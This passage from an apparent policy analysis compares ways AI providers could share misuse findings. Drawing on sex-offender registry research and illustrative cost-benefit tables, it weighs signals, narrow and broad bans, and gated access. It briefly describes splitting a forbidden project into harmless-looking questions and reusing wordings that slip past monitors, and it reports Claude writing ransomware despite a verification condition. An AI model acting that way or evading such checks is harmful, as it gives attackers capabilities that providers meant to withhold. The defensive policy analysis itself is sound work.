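Ellman (2022), a critic of registries who took part in the debate, reports in *Following Delays, American Law Institute Gives Final Approval* that the Justice Department, 36 state attorneys general and NCMEC all objected to the plan. The Institute's members rejected a motion to bring back the public website and passed three of Ellman's motions, one of which dropped the duty to report internet and phone identifiers. NCMEC had complained that the revised code would leave some adults who rape children off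 the registry, according to Forensic Magazine's *Proposed Changes to Sexual Assault Laws Put Children at Risk*. Just Future instead objects in *American Law Institute Model Penal Code* that the Institute shouldn't endorse any registry.

The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2021) raised a more practical objection, arguing that police can already look up anyone's criminal record with little delay, so even a closed registry adds little. This objection is weaker for AI because providers have no shared record to look up. A signal may be the only way for a second company to learn what the first one found.

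The Institute's plan is carefully argued, but it isn't evidence that closed registries work. Ontario keeps its registry closed to the public, and Logan notes that the ministry that runs it says confidentiality contributes to a high compliance rate. The ministry has no comparison group to support this claim. If it is right, AI companies may find it easier to recognize people under shared signals than under automatic bans, because a user who expects the second company to consider them fairly has less reason to sign up under a false name.

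### Sorting people by offense or by risk

Narrow bans apply to people based on what they did. The federal registry tiers also classify people this way, and they are poor predictors of who will reoffend.

*A Multi-State Recidivism Study Using Static-99R and Static-2002 Risk Scores* (Zgoba, Miner and colleagues, 2012) followed 1,789 sex offenders released from prison in Florida, Minnesota, New Jersey and South Carolina. The researchers assigned each person to a federal tier and counted new arrests for sex crimes. In Florida, police rearrested 24.2% of the middle tier within ten years but 6.9% of the highest tier. The other three states showed no significant difference between tiers. The sample provides almost no evidence about the lowest tier, because few people go to state prison for crimes that minor.

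The states' own systems did somewhat better. In the same study, 17.9% of people in the states' higher tiers were rearrested within ten years, compared with 11.5% of the rest. *Adam Walsh Act* (Freeman and Sandler, 2010) tested the federal tiers on registrants in New York, which classifies people by individual risk. According to Logan, people in the lowest federal tier reoffended at higher rates than those New York considered moderate or high risk.

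Risk scores also predict reoffending better than the federal tiers do, but not well enough to be reliable. The most common tool, Static-99R, adds up ten facts about a man's age, relationships, victims and criminal record. Researchers measure its accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't reoffend. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. *Long Term Recidivism Rates Among Individuals at High Risk to Sexually Reoffend* reports that Static-99R averages 0.66 to 0.68 in large pooled analyses. *Assessing the Dimensional Structure and Measurement Invariance of STABLE-2007 Scores* cites similar figures and calls this "moderate predictive validity". Zgoba and colleagues had incomplete records, and the simplified score they could calculate for most of their sample had an AUC of only about 0.6.

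Even a higher AUC can still leave many false positives. *A Static-99R Validation Study on Individuals With Mental Disorders* followed 100 people for five years and found an AUC of 0.79. The best cutoff identified 73% of those who reoffended, but only about a quarter of the people it marked as high-risk (8 of 31, inferred from the reported figures) went on to commit another sex crime.

No comparable tool exists for AI misuse, and building one would require follow-up data that companies don't publish. A tool as accurate as Static-99R could help a company decide which accounts to check first but would be a bad basis for excluding anyone.

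The potential damage from a second attempt, rather than its likelihood, therefore justifies narrow bans. The length of the ban is a separate decision that should depend more on evidence about the person. Logan similarly proposes that registries combine the seriousness of the offense with a risk assessment.

Lists based on categories also tend to grow. When Wyoming switched from listing people by risk to listing them by conviction, its registry went from 125 people to 1,450, according to a news report that Logan cites. Providers that adopted narrow bans would face the same pressure to add a category after each scandal.

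### Verifying users of dangerous capabilities

The case for gated access starts from the fact that an AI model can't always tell from a question's text who is asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher needs to know this, but so might someone who wants to make a virus harder for the immune system to detect. Refusing to answer would fail the researcher, but if the model answers, an attacker can split a forbidden project into many harmless-looking questions.

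Wybitul proposes sorting answers by risk and asking for stronger credentials as the risk rises. In one illustration, basic biology needs no check, instructions for a gene-editing technique need proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins need a biosafety certificate. An identity check would cost less than $2 per user. Even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only about 0.85% of all queries, though a virologist might face checks all day. The proposal is conceptual and untested. Wybitul also acknowledges that linking questions to real names creates a risk of surveillance, and that researchers in some countries can't get the certificates.

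OpenAI has put a similar idea into practice for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access, with different responses to requests about the same published software flaw:

| Level | Who gets it | Write a working attack to test a repair | Run the attack on a live website |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | No, but it offers safer help | No |
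| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group, after stronger verification | Yes | Yes, for authorized work |

OpenAI trained the special model mainly to refuse less, and it isn't meant to be much better at hacking than the ordinary one. Safeguards for verified defenders still block requests for help with things like stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems. OpenAI also requires individuals with the most permissive access to protect their logins against phishing, since anyone who stole such an account would gain the same access.

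The program has grown along with the models. In April 2026, OpenAI opened it to more defenders, with levels based on identity checks and "trust signals" (Chowdhry, *OpenAI*, 2026). In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach "Critical", the company's highest rating for hacking ability. OpenAI limited the released version to defensive uses and planned to open stronger functions in stages through a program for defenders (ITmedia NEWS, *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に*, 2026). In November, it launched a specialized version for vulnerability research (Riley, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, 2026).

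The AI capabilities that access controls restrict are now considerable. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the model beat the British government's hardest hacking test in all 12 runs with its safeguards off.

OpenAI's account of the program gives no figures for misuse prevented, impostors caught or honest applicants refused. There is some evidence that checks are weak in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026), a security worker describes getting approval within days, on the condition that writing ransomware remained off limits. Claude then wrote ransomware anyway, and Helton concluded that the verification "wasn't exactly robust". This is one person's experience from April 2026, but it shows that a verification program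 can fail both by admitting people too easily and by letting them do more than it should.

Anthropic has restricted access to its Mythos models more tightly, at first by choosing which companies could use them. By November 2026, organizations in biomedical research as well as cybersecurity could apply for access.

For biological design tools, Feldman, Feldman and Antón (2026) propose customer checks modeled on those of banks. Universities and other research institutions would vouch for their own researchers and take responsibility for vetting them. Software would compare the tool's outputs with known biological sequences, and providers would watch for behavior that doesn't fit the declared research. Vouching is the most useful addition, because a university knows much more about a doctoral student than a provider can learn from a passport photograph. It would do less for independent researchers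 and small startups, and the proposal is too recent to have a track record.

### Harm prevented and people wrongly excluded

Signals, narrow bans and broad bans all work by recognizing people whom another company has caught, so the earlier formula for ban lists covers all three:

harm prevented = harm attempted × share by listed people × match rate × share not displaced

All the inputs below are invented for illustration. People attempt $500 million of harm a year through the participating providers, and these providers make 10,000 findings of misuse, each about a different person. The calculation counts only what sharing adds, because each provider bans the people it catches even without sharing.

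| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harm by people with a finding against them | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Match rate | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share not displaced | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Harm prevented if everyone recognized is excluded | $1 million | $12 million | $54 million |

Broad bans prevent the full amount in the last row. The other two designs prevent less:

- Under signals, the second company excludes only people whose misuse it can confirm. Suppose that it can do so for 60% of real misusers.
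- Narrow bans cover only 500 of the 10,000 people. Suppose that these 500 account for half of the harm that all 10,000 would cause.

Suppose that 20% of the original findings are wrong, and that an independent second check clears nine in ten of the innocent people. Broad bans have no second check, so they wrongly exclude 2,000 people. With signals, the second check reduces this to 200. Narrow bans, with a second reviewer for each of the 500 cases, wrongly exclude 10. The match rate doesn't reduce these numbers, because innocent people have no reason to hide, so they sign up with their usual email address and card.

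| | Harm prevented (low) | Harm prevented (middle) | Harm prevented (high) | People wrongly excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | $0.6 million | $7.2 million | $32.4 million | 200 |
| Narrow bans | $0.5 million | $6 million | $27 million | 10 |
| Broad bans | $1 million | $12 million | $54 million | 2,000 |

Broad bans always prevent the most harm, but they are the least selective. In the middle case, they prevent $6,000 of harm for each person they wrongly exclude, compared with $36,000 for signals and $600,000 for narrow bans. If a wrongful exclusion costs $12,500 a year, as it does for the programmer in the earlier example, broad bans do more harm than good in the middle case.

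The comparison also makes broad bans look better than they are because it covers only one year. If nobody corrected the mistakes, broad bans would wrongly exclude 20,000 people after ten years, compared with 20 at any one time under two-year narrow bans. Old entries prevent less misuse as people's risk falls, but the wrongly listed programmer still loses $12,500 a year.

### Which inputs change the ranking

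Subtracting $12,500 for each wrongful exclusion gives a net benefit. The next table starts from the middle case and changes one input at a time. Figures are in millions of dollars.

| Change | Signals | Narrow bans | Broad bans | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 5.9 | −13.0 | Narrow bans |
| Match rate is 20%, not 40% | 1.1 | 2.9 | −19.0 | Narrow bans |
| Match rate is 60% | 8.3 | 8.9 | −7.0 | Narrow bans |
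| The second company confirms 90% of misusers, not 60% | 8.3 | 5.9 | −13.0 | Signals |
| Grave cases account for 25% of listed people's harm, not 50% | 4.7 | 2.9 | −13.0 | Signals |
| 2% of findings are wrong, not 20% | 7.0 | 6.0 | 9.5 | Broad bans |
| A wrongful exclusion costs $2,000, not $12,500 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 8.0 | Broad bans |

Changing the share not displaced to 20% or 60% has the same effect as changing the match rate. Each strongly affects how much sharing achieves, but neither changes the order of the designs on its own. If all three inputs in the formula take their high values, signals come out slightly ahead, at $29.9 million against $29 million for broad bans and $26.9 million for narrow ones, because sharing then prevents enough harm to make covering more people worthwhile.

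The choice between signals and narrow bans depends mainly on how concentrated the harm is in grave cases and how much a second company can find out for itself. With the other inputs at their middle values, signals do better if the second company can confirm more than about 70% of real misusers. It might manage that for a fraud ring that uses the same websites and payment cards everywhere, but is unlikely to for a lone user with a new, nearly empty account. Narrow bans do better if grave cases account for more than about 40% of the harm that listed people would cause.

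Broad bans would rank first only if the original findings were wrong less than about 4% of the time, or if a wrongful exclusion cost less than about $2,700. Companies are more likely to reach that accuracy for common violations such as spam than for rare and serious misuse, but few people would want a lifetime ban from every provider for spam.

Signals also depend on companies investigating the warnings they receive. If a busy safety team closes every account it gets a warning about, signals work like broad bans and wrongly exclude 2,000 people instead of 200. Narrow bans have a similar weakness, because a second reviewer who knows the first one's decision may just agree with it.

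The formula leaves out how exclusion changes behavior. Broad bans might discourage some people from misusing AI, but they leave banned users with less to lose.

### Gated access needs its own calculation

Gated access doesn't depend on anyone having been caught before, so the share of harm by listed people doesn't limit it. It can stop a first-time attacker, as long as the attack needs a capability behind the gate:

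harm prevented = harm attempted × share that needs a gated capability × share the gate stops × share not displaced

The inputs are again illustrative, with the same $500 million of attempted harm:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that needs a gated capability | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Share the gate stops | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Share not displaced | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Harm prevented | $1 million | $20 million | $96 million |

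The cost falls mainly on honest users who can't pass the checks. Suppose 50,000 people have a legitimate need for the gated capabilities, 2% of them can't pass, and each of these 1,000 people loses $2,000 a year. They lose less than a banned programmer because they can still use the ordinary chatbot. Adding $2 for each identity check brings the total cost to $2.1 million, which leaves a net benefit of $17.9 million in the middle case and a net loss of $1.1 million in the low case.

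On these numbers, gated access does better than narrow bans if at least 8% of the attempted harm needs a gated capability. It does nothing about the rest, such as phishing or stalking with an ordinary chatbot.

Gated access also makes monitoring more effective. Suppose a biological weapons project takes 100 requests, and software has an independent 3% chance of catching each one. The company then has about a 95% chance of catching at least one. Without a gate, the attacker could spread the requests over 100 anonymous accounts and lose only a few of them. If access requires a verified identity, the attacker can lose the only one they have at the first detection. The 95% is optimistic, because an attacker who finds a wording that gets past the software once can use it again.

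Displacement is the least certain input. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so a company would have to keep moving the gate to newer capabilities for it to stay useful.

Companies could also combine gated access with a short shared list. A provider that already checks identity documents can compare them with the list of people under a narrow ban, which solves much of the problem of recognizing banned people for the capabilities that matter most. If all the grave misuse needed gated capabilities and the match rate rose from 40% to 90%, narrow bans would prevent $13.5 million of harm instead of $6 million. Gated access alone would prevent some of that harm, so the two benefits can't be added together. The list would help most against people who could otherwise pass the checks, such as a qualified biologist whom another company had caught working on a weapon.
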